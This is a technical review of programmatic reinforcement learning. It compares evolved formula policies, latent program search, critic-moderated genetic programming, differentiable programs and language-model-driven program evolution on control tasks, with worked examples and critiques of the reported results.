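Hein and colleagues designed their method for industrial systems such as gas and wind turbines, where trying out thousands of random formulas is impractical. Such systems do produce records of states, actions, rewards and next states. The researchers used these records to train a world model made of neural networks, with a separate network to predict the change in each state variable. They then evolved formulas on this model. A formula's fitness was its average return from a fixed set of starting states, and they used the real environment only for the final test.

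The three test tasks were all simulations. In mountain car, a weak motor has to rock a car back and forth until it gets up a hill, and every step before the top earns a reward of -1. In cart-pole, the controller pushes a cart to keep a pole upright and bring the cart to the middle of its track. The industrial benchmark simulates a plant under a changing load. The controller adjusts three settings to reduce fuel consumption and wear, and the effects of its actions are partly delayed and random.

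The researchers also trained a neural policy on the same world model for each task. The table gives penalties, which are returns with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The network's size is measured as the complexity of an equivalent formula.

| Task | Network's size | Network's penalty | Penalty of evolved formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | 1,581 | 41.0 | median 41.8 from size 5 |
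| Cart-pole | 2,471 | 27.1 | median 27.5 or less from size 13 |
| Industrial benchmark | 43,617 | 165.5 | median worse, best run slightly better |

The smallest mountain-car policy, of size 1, sets the force equal to the velocity, so the motor always pushes in the direction the car is already rolling. This gets the car to the top, and longer formulas only get it there sooner. The remaining gap to the network is small. Penalties of 41.0 and 41.8 would correspond to about 63 and 65 steps if every episode took equally long.

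Ten independent runs on cart-pole produced formulas with the same variables and nearly the same ratios between coefficients. This agreement is some evidence that the formulas reflect the task rather than chance.

The ranking changed when Hein and colleagues tested the policies outside the world model. From size 11 upwards, the median formula beat the network on cart-pole, and evolved formulas also beat it on the industrial benchmark. They conclude that the networks had learned to exploit errors in the world model, while the short formulas were too restricted to do so. This explanation is plausible, but the results don't show that a formula would beat a network trained on the real system, because both kinds of policy had learned from the same flawed model.

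Hein and colleagues also evolved formulas to copy the network's actions. The copies did nearly as well as the directly evolved formulas on mountain car. They were worse and less consistent on cart-pole and failed on the industrial benchmark, even though the copying runs used populations ten times as large. However, the copying was plain behavioural cloning, and a method such as DAgger might have narrowed the gap.

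*BASIL* (2025), which evolves short lists of rules by running them in the environment, criticises this approach for relying on old recordings and having no mechanism to preserve a variety of good policies. For a turbine, learning from recordings is the goal. The criticism about variety is fairer, though the new random programs that make up 30% of each generation do provide some.

### Policies that remember

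Measurements of the plant in the industrial benchmark do not capture its full state, so Hein and colleagues let the formulas use measurements from up to 30 steps back. De Vries and colleagues argue that this scales poorly, since every additional past measurement enlarges the search. They instead evolve the memory itself, as a set of numbers that each have a formula for their rate of change. Another formula computes the action from these numbers.

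A policy is then a set of trees, and the genetic operations must account for the trees' different roles. Crossover exchanges material only between trees in the same position, or swaps whole trees. Each operation changes only some of a policy's trees, so the steps through the search space stay small.

In one experiment, the controller has to move a mass on a spring to a target. It receives noisy readings of the position and none of the velocity. The best evolved policy was:

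```
force      = 0.45*(a1 + target)
rate of a1 = 2*a2 - force + target
rate of a2 = -a2 - 0.99*force + position
```

In the last line, the search found a substitute for the missing velocity measurement. The mass's acceleration in this experiment equals the force minus the position, apart from small random disturbances, so −0.99 × force + position is almost exactly the acceleration with its sign reversed. Accumulating acceleration gives velocity, so a2 is a rough estimate of the recent velocity, also with its sign reversed. The −a2 term makes older readings fade.

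The best policy without memory was `force = 0.75*target - 0.11`, which ignores the position. Its fitness (higher is better) was −903, compared with −63 for the policy with memory and −73 for a neural network with memory. On a simulated chemical reactor with varying properties, the scores were −1,059 without memory, −845 with it, and −1,018 for the network. The network scored best on all three versions of the two-link pendulum.

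The evolved policies with memory beat the network in three of the seven experiments. They had between 12 and 27 symbols, while the networks had between 191 and 272. But these figures are for the best of 20 runs, and the runs varied a lot. When the spring's properties changed between trials, many policies with memory beat every policy without it, but others did worse than all of them. The networks were also a modest baseline. They had five memory variables, and the researchers trained them by an evolutionary method with the same population size and number of generations.

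A short policy with memory can still be hard to interpret. The reactor policy multiplies the square of one memory variable by another and adds a term with a logarithm. De Vries and colleagues could describe what each variable does, but they concede that its relation to the control signal isn't always easy to understand.

### Searching a learned map of programs

Trivedi and colleagues tried to replace the discontinuous space of programs with a smoother one. Their system, LEAPS, trains one network to turn a Karel program into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to turn the vector back into a program. The vectors form a latent space, in which programs that behave alike should lie close together.

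The researchers generated 50,000 random programs, without any task in mind, and used 35,000 of them for training. The training has three objectives: the decoded program should have the same text as the original, it should produce the same actions, and another network should be able to predict the program's actions from the vector alone. In tests on reproducing the behaviour of given programs, the full system scored 0.84 out of 1.1, compared with 0.67 for a version trained only on the text.

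LEAPS then searches the map with the cross-entropy method, which Lin, Lee and colleagues, in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*, describe as a loop:

1. Choose a random vector as the centre of the search.
2. Add random noise to it to make a population of vectors.
3. Decode each vector into a program, run it, and measure its return.
4. Average the best vectors, make the result the new centre, and return to step 2.

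LEAPS solved two of its six Karel tasks, climbing stairs and finding the way through a small maze. It scored only 0.18 out of 1 for collecting markers in a house and 0.45 for harvesting a full grid. LEAPS struggles to find programs unlike those it learned from, and Trivedi and colleagues explain that the harvesting program they wrote by hand was longer and more complex than most of the random training programs.

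In *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis searched the program text directly to test whether the map was any help. They used hill climbing, which has mutation but no crossover and keeps only one current program. The search starts from a random program and generates 250 mutated versions, each made by replacing a branch of the program's tree with a random new one. If a version earns a higher return, the search continues from that version. Otherwise, it restarts from a new random program. Each run could evaluate up to a million programs.

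Hill climbing solved all six original tasks. The next table gives average returns, out of 1, on four harder tasks. Beam search, which keeps several good vectors instead of averaging them, searches the same kind of map more effectively.

| Task | LEAPS | Beam search on the map | Hill climbing on the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a marker to open a door, then reach a goal | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Visit every cell once | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
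| Put a marker in every cell | 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect markers as a growing snake | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

Part of LEAPS's deficit came from its search method rather than the map. Beam search closed the whole gap on one of the four tasks and most of it on another. Lin and colleagues also improved the results by lowering the score of any vector close to one they had already found. Taking the best of ten programs, they raised the harvesting score from 0.45 to 0.80.

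Carvalho, Tjhia and Lelis ran hill climbing from 10,000 random starting points in two spaces, one of program text and one of vectors that represent programs. Searching the text was always at least as likely to reach a given return as searching the vectors, and often much more likely. Neighbouring programs behaved about equally alike in both spaces, so smoothness doesn't explain the difference. On the door task, the vector space contained good programs. The researchers found one that earned 0.72 when they started from the vector of a program they already knew to be good, but none of the random starts led to such a program.

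Mutating the text was also faster, taking about 2 milliseconds per candidate compared with 29 for decoding a vector. These results are strong evidence against these particular maps, but they all come from Karel programs of at most 45 symbols. The researchers leave open whether a better map could help.

### The cost of judging every candidate

Every search described here has to run each candidate to measure how well it performs. For cart-pole, Hein and colleagues evaluated 1,000 formulas in each of 1,000 generations, running each formula from 1,000 starting states for up to 100 steps, or up to 100 billion simulated steps per search. This was feasible because their world model was small and they could evaluate a whole population in parallel. De Vries and colleagues used 32 rollouts per policy, or between about 500,000 and 3 million rollouts per search.

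Fewer rollouts per program would save time, but selection would more often favour programs that were merely lucky. Suppose 1,000 programs are equally good, and luck makes each one's return vary with a standard deviation of 10. After one rollout each, the top-scoring program will appear about 32 points better than it is. With three rollouts each, the overestimate falls to about 19 points, and with 100 it falls to about 3.

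Rollouts can also fail to guide the search. Gumin and colleagues point out that in many of their games, every program in a random first population may earn zero. There is then no basis for selecting one program over another.

Classical evolution can still do well when researchers run enough rollouts. In *Multi-Action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Vacher, Beuve and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Half Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with one program for each of its six joints. They placed one of five obstacles in its way, such as a wall to climb or a tunnel to crawl through. Each generation had 1,000 candidates, each run for three episodes of up to 1,000 steps, so one generation could use three million steps.

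When Vacher and colleagues trained evolved programs on each of five obstacles separately, the programs learned all five, although one of the five runs on the stairs failed. Soft Actor-Critic, a standard method for training neural policies, learned the tunnel quickly but generally needed over a million steps for the maze and the stairs. It never got over the wall, and only one of its five runs learned to jump. Vacher and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which evolved programs matched or beat neural policies on tasks with up to three action dimensions but fell behind on tasks with more. Their own result, on a task with six action dimensions, is an encouraging exception, though they designed the benchmark themselves.

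They then trained programs on all five obstacles at once, which required 15 episodes per candidate. The method of selection mattered here because a tournament compares overall scores, so a program that has mastered only the wall may lose to one that is mediocre everywhere. Lexicase selection puts the obstacles in a random order, keeps the candidates that do best on the first, and then repeats this with the remaining candidates on each later obstacle. A specialist therefore survives when its obstacle comes up early. Lexicase selection worked best with a graph of programs that switches between several sets of joint controllers, and this combination did significantly better on the full set of obstacles than the three alternatives they tried.

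Most of these rollouts measure programs that the search soon discards, which is why some researchers take the fitness from a learned critic instead.

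## How can a critic guide the evolution?

A critic can score a program's actions without the program being run in the environment. It learns from the steps the agent records, and can then score the actions that any number of programs would take in the recorded states. Deproost and colleagues based their 2024 method, critic-moderated genetic programming (CM-GP), on this idea. Two neural critics provide the information that genetic programming would otherwise get from rollouts. An evolved program acts as the agent's policy throughout training, so there is no finished network for it to copy.

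### The critics come from TD3

CM-GP is a modified version of TD3 (Twin Delayed Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient), an actor–critic method for actions that are continuous numbers, such as a steering angle. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) introduced TD3 because critics tend to overestimate returns. The actor favours actions with high estimates, some of which are high only by mistake, and the critic's update rule spreads these errors to earlier states.

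TD3 therefore trains two critics and moves both towards a target based on the lower of their estimates:

target = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′))

With a reward of 1, γ = 0.9 and an estimate of 6 for the next step, a single critic would give a target of 6.4. If the second critic's estimate is 5, the target falls to 5.5. TD3 also adds a little noise to a′ and updates the actor less often than the critics. The lower estimate can be too low, and *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites several studies that found this.

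To improve the actor, TD3 multiplies two slopes, which *Evolutionary Action Selection for Gradient-based Policy Learning* (2022) writes out in roughly this form:

∇θ J = mean over states of ∇a Q₁(s, a) × ∇θ π(s)

The first slope is how fast the critic's estimate rises as the action changes, and the second is how fast the action changes with the network's weights θ. A program built from discrete operators has no useful second slope, so CM-GP replaces it with evolution. It keeps the first slope, computed from the average of both critics.

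### How five numbers become a program

Each program is a list of five real numbers, called genes. A positive gene is a constant, and a negative gene selects an operator. A stack machine reads the genes from left to right, and operators take their inputs from the stack. The stack starts with 20 copies of the state, with y on top and x beneath it, so no gene has to stand for a state variable.

The SimpleGoal formula −cos(cos(y)), for example, comes from a program equivalent to these five genes:

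```
cos   -cos   66.3   abs   select
```

The first gene replaces y with cos(y), and the second turns this into −cos(cos(y)). The next two put 66.3 on the pile and take its absolute value. The last gene, `select`, removes the top three values and checks whether the first is above zero. If so, it returns the second, −cos(cos(y)). Otherwise, it returns the third, x. Since 66.3 is above zero, it never returns x, and simplification leaves only −cos(cos(y)).

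Deproost and colleagues wanted small changes in a gene to have small effects, so the machine adds a random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to a gene before converting it to the whole number that identifies an operator. It runs the whole program ten times and averages the outputs. Suppose −4 means sine, −3 means cosine, and the machine rounds down. A gene of −3.2 then gives sine in about 70% of runs and cosine in 30%, so for an input of 0.5 the average output is about 0.60. A mutation to −3.1 raises the average to about 0.64. Without the random number, the output would stay the same until the gene crossed a whole number, and then it would jump.

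Constants get a random sign in every run, so that untrained programs do not favour one direction. A constant of 0.5 therefore averages about zero, unless the program fixes its sign with `abs` or `-abs`.

The smoothing probably helps less than it could, because the settings allow mutations between −10 and 10. If each mutation adds a random amount from this range, only one in ten moves a gene by less than 1, and most of the others replace an operator with an unrelated one. The smoothing can also mislead the reader, because a printed program shows one operator per gene, even where the gene lies between two operators and behaved as a mixture of both during the search.

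### One update, with numbers

Training repeats this loop:

1. The best program so far acts in the environment, and the agent stores each step.
2. The critics learn from a sample of the stored steps.
3. Every 128 steps, CM-GP takes a batch of stored states and computes the best program's action in each.
4. It calculates the slope of the critics' average estimate with respect to these actions and adds the slope to the actions. It repeats this up to 50 times, but stops once the actions have moved by more than 1 in total.
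5. It evolves the population for 20 generations towards the improved actions, and the fittest program becomes the new policy.

The early stop in step 4 appears in the paper's text but not in its pseudocode. The text doesn't specify whether the limit applies to each state or to the whole batch.

Suppose the horizontal program is −cos(cos(y)), the batch has only two states, and the limit applies to the batch. The critics' slopes are made up, and they stay constant to keep the arithmetic simple.

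At (0.65, 0.5), the agent is just to the right of the forbidden square. The program's action is −0.64, which moves the agent into the square, to x = 0.586. As the action increases, one critic's estimate rises with a slope of 0.03 and the other's with 0.01, so the average slope is 0.02. CM-GP also averages over the two states in the batch, which halves the slope to 0.01. Fifty steps therefore raise the action by 0.5, to −0.14.

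At (0.8, 0.9), the critics' average slope is −0.004, and the same calculation lowers the action from −0.81 to −0.91. The two actions have moved by 0.6 in total, which is within the limit. If the slope in the first state had been three times as steep, the loop would have stopped after 32 steps.

The population now evolves towards −0.14 and −0.91. The fitness of a program is:

fitness = (1 − MSE) × (state variables used ÷ state variables available)

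MSE is the mean-squared error between the program's actions and the improved ones. The second factor encourages programs to respond to the state instead of always producing the same number.

| Horizontal program | Action at (0.65, 0.5) | Action at (0.8, 0.9) | MSE | Variables used | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −cos(cos(y)) | −0.64 | −0.81 | 0.13 | 1 of 2 | 0.44 |
| −x·y | −0.33 | −0.72 | 0.04 | 2 of 2 | 0.96 |

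If evolution finds −x·y, this program will replace the old one. It moves the agent from the first state to about x = 0.62, just outside the forbidden square. CM-GP makes this improvement without running any episodes to compare the two programs.

### What the critic saves

For comparison, Deproost and colleagues ran plain genetic programming with the same population settings and scored each program by its return in one episode. With 50 programs and 20 generations, one update can take about 1,000 episodes, or up to 50,000 steps, while CM-GP takes 128 steps between updates. The ratio exaggerates the reduction in steps, however, because an episode measures a program's actual return and the critics only estimate it.

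The researchers ran CM-GP, plain genetic programming and ordinary TD3 five times each on SimpleGoal. TD3 learned the task in the fewest steps. CM-GP needed more but reached a similar return. According to the results section, plain genetic programming needed "an order of magnitude" more steps than CM-GP to produce good programs. In the conclusion, the researchers claim an advantage of "several orders of magnitude", which would mean at least a hundredfold, but the experiment supports only the smaller claim.

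Even the tenfold saving depends on the settings. Plain genetic programming would need fewer steps with a smaller population. A single episode is a noisy test because the starting position is random, and an agent that starts far from the goal can earn more reward for its progress. Running several episodes per program would give more reliable scores but require more steps.

CM-GP saves environment steps but needs a lot of computation. A run of 15,000 steps took about 8 hours on 40 processor cores, or nearly two seconds per step, in an environment where a step requires only a little arithmetic. Learning starts at step 2,000, so a run includes about 100 updates, each with up to 1,000 candidates per action dimension and ten executions of every candidate. This would be a good trade on a real machine, where each step takes time and causes wear, but running the programs directly in a fast simulator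 may take less computation.

The short runs also limit the comparison with TD3. In *Explainable RL Policies by Distilling to Locally-Specialized Linear Policies*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2025) returned to SimpleGoal and trained TD3 for 500,000 steps, more than 30 times as long. The 2024 experiment doesn't show whether an evolved program would still match a network after that much training.

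Other methods also save episodes. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) describes ProRL, which writes scheduling policies as programs. It changes a program's structure by local search and tunes its constants by Bayesian optimisation, as Verma and colleagues did for their racing controllers. Even when limited to 100 episodes, it outperformed standard scheduling heuristics and PPO, a common method for training neural policies. However, its programs can use existing heuristics as building blocks, which give the search much more prior knowledge than CM-GP's sines and cosines do.

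### The programs are still fitted by squared error

Deproost and colleagues criticise distillation for minimising the squared error between a program and a network, which can lead to a poor return. CM-GP uses better targets, but evolution still fits programs to them by minimising squared error, with every state weighted equally. A program can therefore have a low error despite one disastrous action.

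In the two-state example, suppose one candidate matches the improved action at (0.8, 0.9) but outputs −0.53 beside the forbidden square. This takes the agent to x = 0.597, inside the square, and the candidate's MSE is 0.076. A second candidate matches the improved action beside the square but outputs only −0.50 at (0.8, 0.9), which just makes the agent move more slowly there. Its MSE is 0.084. If both candidates use both coordinates, CM-GP prefers the first because its MSE is lower, even though it ends the episode with a penalty of −10.

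CM-GP does avoid two other weaknesses of distillation. The stored states come from the programs' own episodes, as in DAgger. The targets start from the current program's actions and stay close to them, as in PROPEL, so a slightly different program has a fair chance of matching them. But CM-GP has no equivalent of the test lap in NDPS, which stops the search when a new program earns less than the old one. In CM-GP, the program with the highest fitness replaces the current one even if its return is lower.

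Alternatively, a program's fitness could be the critics' average estimate for its own actions. This would penalise the candidate that enters the square, provided the critics had learned that the square is dangerous. However, evolution could then favour programs whose actions are far from any in the data, where the critics may be badly wrong. Fitting programs to nearby targets is a cruder measure of quality, but it keeps the search closer to actions the agent has tried.

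The second factor in the fitness also causes problems when the MSE is above 1. A program that ignores the state always scores 0, so it beats any state-dependent program with an error that large. At an MSE of 1.4, a program that uses both coordinates scores −0.4 and a program that uses one scores −0.2, even though the factor is meant to favor programs that use both. The exponential operator can easily produce errors this large. At x = 0.8, −exp(x) is about −2.2, so if the target is −0.91 the squared error is about 1.7, unless the method first clips the output to the permitted range. The problem should matter mostly early in training, when many programs fit badly.

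When programs fit well, the factor penalizes simple formulas. A one-variable formula that matches every target scores 0.5, the same as a two-variable formula with an MSE of 0.5. Evolution may also have produced programs that get around the rule. All four horizontal formulas that Deproost and colleagues printed mention both coordinates in their raw form, but within the square each depends on only one, as one would expect if programs get credit for variables that don't affect their output.

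### When the critics are wrong

In the worked example, the critics' slope pointed away from the forbidden square, but a perfectly accurate critic would not have given such a slope. From (0.65, 0.5), practically every action with a horizontal part below −0.5 takes the agent into the square, so an action changed from −0.64 to −0.60 still ends the episode and earns the same penalty. The true return improves only at −0.5, where it jumps. CM-GP relies on the neural critics to smooth this jump into a slope. The actions won't move if the critics smooth it too little, but too much smoothing will make the agent avoid safe positions near the square as well.

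A critic's slope can also point in the wrong direction. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that overestimation and accumulated variance make the slope an actor follows diverge from the true one. In CM-GP, the 50 steps lead towards whatever the critics rate highly, including actions they overrate. Averaging the two critics helps when their errors differ, but not when both make the same mistake. Shared mistakes are likely where data are scarce. If the programs nearly always move left and down, the critics have few examples from which to estimate the returns of other moves.

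If a program in CM-GP adopts a bad correction, the agent soon acts on it and stores the result, and the critics learn from the mistake. A fixed critic and a fixed set of recordings cannot offer this safeguard. CM-GP also limits the damage by restricting how far the actions can move in one update. Short formulas may help too, since Hein and colleagues found that theirs were less able than networks to exploit errors in a learned world model, but nobody has shown that this applies to errors in a critic.

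A harder task would also expose a limit of the program format. BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, has 24 state variables. An operator in CM-GP takes at most three inputs and returns one output, so five operators can use at most 11 different values from the pile. Programs can only take values from the top, so they could never use the first 13 variables. More genes would solve this but would enlarge the search and make the programs longer. The experiment could not reveal the problem because SimpleGoal has only two variables.

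### Learning the structure by gradient

Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Without Oracles*, also do without a teacher, but they make the program itself differentiable. Their method, π-PRL, uses a language of controllers and if-then-else statements. An ordinary if-then-else runs one branch. In π-PRL it runs both and blends their outputs:

output = σ(B) · C + (1 − σ(B)) · E

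B is a weighted sum of state variables, C and E are the outputs of the two branches, and σ is a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If B is 2, σ(B) is 0.88, so the action is 88% of the first branch's output plus 12% of the second's. A small change to the weights in B now has a small effect on the action, so gradient methods can tune those weights.

π-PRL treats the program's structure in the same way. Wherever the grammar allows a choice, for example between a controller and another if-then-else, it computes all the options and blends them using trainable weights. It alternates between improving the constants with the structure's weights fixed and improving those weights with the constants fixed. Both steps follow an estimate of each action's advantage, so π-PRL also depends on learned judgements of actions. When the return stops improving, the method keeps the option with the highest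 weight at each choice and trains the constants of the resulting program again.

Qiu and Zhu tested it on simulated robots, including a four-legged one called Ant that had to cross a maze. The table gives the final distance to the target as a share of the starting distance, so lower is better. The middle column shows results for programs that imitate a neural policy using the approach Verma and colleagues developed for their racing car.

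| Task | π-PRL | Program imitating a network | π-PRL with linear controllers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, maze | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.87 |
| Ant, random target | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Half Cheetah, hurdles | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Robot arm, pushing an object | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

These results support the case against teachers, because the program closest to a network did worse on every task than one trained for return. The last column is less encouraging for readability. The successful programs used controllers that mixed neural networks already trained in skills such as walking up or left. When readable linear formulas replaced these controllers, Ant hardly got any closer to its target. A reader can learn from the maze program when Ant will head up or right, but not how it moves its legs.

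On three of the four tasks, finding the structure by gradient and then doing a second round of training took fewer steps in total than training the final structure from scratch. In the maze, it took 8 million steps, compared with 4 million from scratch. CM-GP's 15,000 steps are not comparable with these figures because SimpleGoal is a far easier task.

π-PRL needs a smooth version of every construct in its language. It also blends branches, so a reader can't treat a condition as a strict either-or near the boundary. CM-GP only needs slopes for the actions, so its programs can use strict conditions and operators such as truncation.

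### Critics in later distillation

The Brussels group has since used critics to distil trained networks instead of evolving formulas. The idea that action values can improve a distilled policy already appears in an earlier paper with some of the same researchers, *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*. In it, Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues extended a rule-learning algorithm to use the fact that several actions may be nearly equally good in a state.

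The newer methods divide the state space into regions and fit a linear formula to the network's actions in each. In one region of a mountain-car policy, the force is −8.97x + 30.03v − 6.66, where x is the position and v the velocity. The 2025 version used squared error, without a critic, to choose where to add regions. On SimpleGoal, its policies had a mean return of 12.7, and the network had 16.6. About 14% of the runs were outliers with an average return of about −8. Deproost and colleagues attribute these to formulas that were too few or too simple in decisive places, such as the edge of the forbidden square.

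*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé, 2026) uses the network's critic to choose where to add regions. Each region has a centre, and a state belongs to the region whose centre is nearest. After fitting the formulas, the method takes the states far enough from their region's centre and computes the critic's estimate of the value of the formula's action in each. It then clusters the states with the lowest estimates and puts new centres there. The table compares this method with choosing new centres at random, with results averaged over 20 runs.

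| Task | Return: network | Return: critic | Return: random | Regions: critic | Regions: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleGoal | 15.2 | 13.5 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| Mountain car | 93.7 | 90.8 | 91.9 | 5.8 | 14.4 |
| Lunar lander | 161.8 | 154.8 | 160.8 | 55.9 | 152.0 |
| BipedalWalker | 313.0 | 226.0 | 195.1 | 116.7 | 363.8 |

The critic's main benefit was a smaller policy, with 44% to 68% fewer regions. It clearly improved the return only on BipedalWalker, where the return was still far below the network's. The two versions had different numbers of regions, so the comparison doesn't show how well random placement would do with as few regions as the critic used.

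A low value estimate also doesn't always mean that a formula has failed. In SimpleGoal, an agent close to the goal has little reward left to earn for progress. Unless later rewards are heavily discounted, its state has a lower value than a distant one, even if the agent acts perfectly in both. So the method may add regions near the goal where the existing formula is fine.

A follow-up, *Hierarchical Support Vector State Partitioning for Distilling Black Box Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Deproost, Asadi and Nowé, 2026), compares the value of the formula's action with the value of the state instead. The method assigns a formula the states where Q(s, a)/V(s) is above a threshold and fits further formulas to the rest. It separates the two groups with a straight cut through the state space, which is easier to describe than a region defined by its nearest centre. On the lunar lander, ten formulas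 earned a mean return of 166.3, compared with 161.8 for the network and 154.8 for the previous method's 56 formulas.

The reduction from 56 formulas to ten is substantial, but the lead of 4.5 over the network could easily be chance, because the new method's returns had a spread of 31 across 20 experiments. The new method also learned from 1,000 recorded episodes, while the previous method had 100.

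The ratio is also unreliable when values are negative. If V is 10 and the formula's action has a Q of 9, the ratio is 0.9 and a threshold of 1 correctly rejects the action. If V is −10 and Q is −12, the action is still worse than the state's value, but the ratio is 1.2 and the formula keeps the state. The difference V(s) − Q(s, a), which measures the return lost, would identify both actions as worse.

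## What changes when a language model writes the candidate programs?

Genetic programming changes programs at random, and most of the new programs are useless. Several recent systems keep the evolutionary search but have a large language model write the new programs. The model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code, can write a controller from a description of the task. The finished program runs without the model, so the policy is still text that a person can read.

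### Edits with a purpose

*Code Evolution for Control* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual loop of genetic programming, with average return as fitness. The language model writes the first population from a description of the task. Then, in each generation, it receives the code and scores of the fittest programs and writes new versions. The best of the old and new programs survive.

Random crossover can produce code such as (x − 0.5) − x, a long way of writing −0.5. A language model can make a change that suits the problem. If a spacecraft hits the ground too fast, the model can add a threshold that makes the program brake earlier, name it `braking_height` and explain its purpose in a comment.

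The model can also write ordinary Python, so researchers don't have to design a small language first. In *Multimodal LLM-Assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2025) evolved programs that use a standard image-processing library to steer a racing car from a 96-by-96-pixel image, which the five-gene formulas of CM-GP could not do.

Python programs can crash or run forever. In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) sent each failed program back to the model with the error message, up to five times. These repairs accounted for 22% of his 38,289 model calls, and only 41 of 30,000 attempts produced no working program.

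Every candidate requires at least one call to a large model, so these searches try far fewer programs. Hein and colleagues evaluated a million formulas for cart-pole, whereas each of Farmer's searches could try at most 500 programs. What the model learned in training has to compensate for the smaller number of attempts.

### Landing a spacecraft with 200 model calls

Guo and colleagues tested the loop on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad. The state has eight numbers for position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg touches the ground. The program can fire the main engine, fire the left or right engine, or do nothing. An episode counts as a success if its total reward is at least 200.

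The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared three prompting methods, each taken from an earlier system. The FunSearch prompt lists programs from worse to better, and the model has to continue the series. EoH (Evolution of Heuristics) alternates between five instructions, such as combining two parents or changing a parameter. EvoEngineer adds statistics about the episodes, a description of how the program failed and hints about the task.

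| Method | Model calls | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FunSearch | 45 | 9.1 | 22% |
| EoH | 45 | 6.2 | 16% |
| EvoEngineer | 45 | 66.6 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer, longer search | 200 | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO (neural network) | none | 214 | 60% |

The richer prompt appears to help, but the evidence is weak. EvoEngineer leads FunSearch by only 57 points, and the first three rows are averages over five runs with spreads of 34 to 56 points.

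The longer search used about a million environment steps, as many as PPO. Guo and colleagues conclude that the evolved program earns less on average but lands more reliably. However, the 143.6 and the 70% describe a single best program, and the paper reports no spread for it. Each program's fitness came from ten episodes. If the success rate did too, the difference between 70% and 60% is one episode.

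A reward below 200 also doesn't necessarily mean a crash. If successful episodes averaged 250, the evolved program's other episodes must have averaged about −105, which suggests crashes. PPO's must have averaged about 160, which is too high for most of them to have been crashes. In that case, the neural network would be safer, despite its lower success rate.

The winning program has 59 lines and divides the descent into three phases by altitude. In lighter notation, the first phase looks like this, where `vy` is the vertical speed and `w` the rate of rotation:

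```
if y > 0.6:
    if vy < -1.0: return MAIN_ENGINE
    if angle > 0.05 or w > 0.1: return RIGHT_ENGINE
    if angle < -0.05 or w < -0.1: return LEFT_ENGINE
```

A reader can tell from the order of the tests that a craft that is both falling fast and badly tilted fires its main engine first, although this pushes it sideways. But the published code is a simplified excerpt. The full program treats some cases of rotation and leg contact separately, so it may not always fire the main engine first in this situation.

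### Showing the model what went wrong

Hu and colleagues' system, MLES, gives the language model images of each program's behavior, because a score alone doesn't show why a program did badly. MLES runs the program and turns the episode into an image, for example by overlaying several frames of one flight. Two of its four prompts are for generating new strategies. With the other two, the model looks for the fault in the image and then revises the program's rules or its constants. Each program also comes with a "thought", a short description of its strategy.

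Each search could make up to 2,000 requests to GPT-4o-mini, a small model. For the racing task, this cost about 42 US cents. The neural policies trained for the same number of episodes. The table shows averages over five runs. On the lander task, a score above 1 means a successful landing in every training case. On the racing task, a score of 100 means the car completed every track.

| Method | Lander, training | Lander, test | Racing, training | Racing, test |
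|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.63 | 0.65 | 17.8 | 17.6 |
| EoH (no images) | 1.05 | 0.78 | 89.8 | 79.3 |
| MLES | 1.09 | 0.82 | 98.1 | 96.4 |
| PPO | 1.03 | 0.85 | 99.2 | 94.5 |

MLES roughly matched PPO, but it started from a working program, while PPO started from random weights. Without that program, MLES scored only 0.67 on the lander, barely more than the program itself. With the newer GPT-5-mini, it scored 1.01 on the lander from scratch and a perfect 100 on the racing track, so results from older models probably understate what current ones can do.

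The images made a large difference in racing and a small one on the lander. Hu and colleagues report a much larger effect on the lander from another experiment, in which removing the two image-based prompts lowered the score by 42% and the search found nothing better than the starting program. Those two prompts were also the only ones that revise an existing program. EoH revises programs without images and still scored 1.05, so most of the 42% drop comes from losing the revisions rather than the images.

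### What a language-model critic does

In MLES, one model call has to interpret the image, find the fault and write the code, so if the new program is worse, nobody can tell which step failed. *REFLEX* (Wang, 2026) divides the work between two calls. The first is a language-model critic that diagnoses the program but doesn't write code. It receives the task description, the program, its score and an image of its behaviour, and returns four fields: a name for the failure, what is visible in the image, the likely cause in the code, and a suggested fix.

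In one example, the program has to swing a pendulum upright. According to the diagnosis, the pendulum only swings back and forth in the lower half because the program applies a torque proportional to the angle, which works against the swing. The suggested fix is to push in the direction the pendulum is already moving. A second call, the "actor", writes the new program using this diagnosis, the old program and up to three pieces of code from a library of earlier improvements. It does not receive the image.

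The critics in TD3 and CM-GP estimate the value of single actions, whereas REFLEX's critic returns one diagnosis of a whole program. This diagnosis provides no gradient, and advice such as "push in the direction of the swing" doesn't specify how hard to push. But it can propose a new strategy, while the gradient of a value estimate only shows how to adjust the current action.

Experience can correct a value critic, but nothing retrains the language model in REFLEX when its diagnosis is wrong. However, the language model's mistakes do less damage than a value critic's. In CM-GP, the critics' estimates set the targets that determine which program is selected, whereas REFLEX runs every new program in the environment and keeps or discards it based on its measured score. A bad diagnosis in REFLEX therefore mainly wastes model calls.

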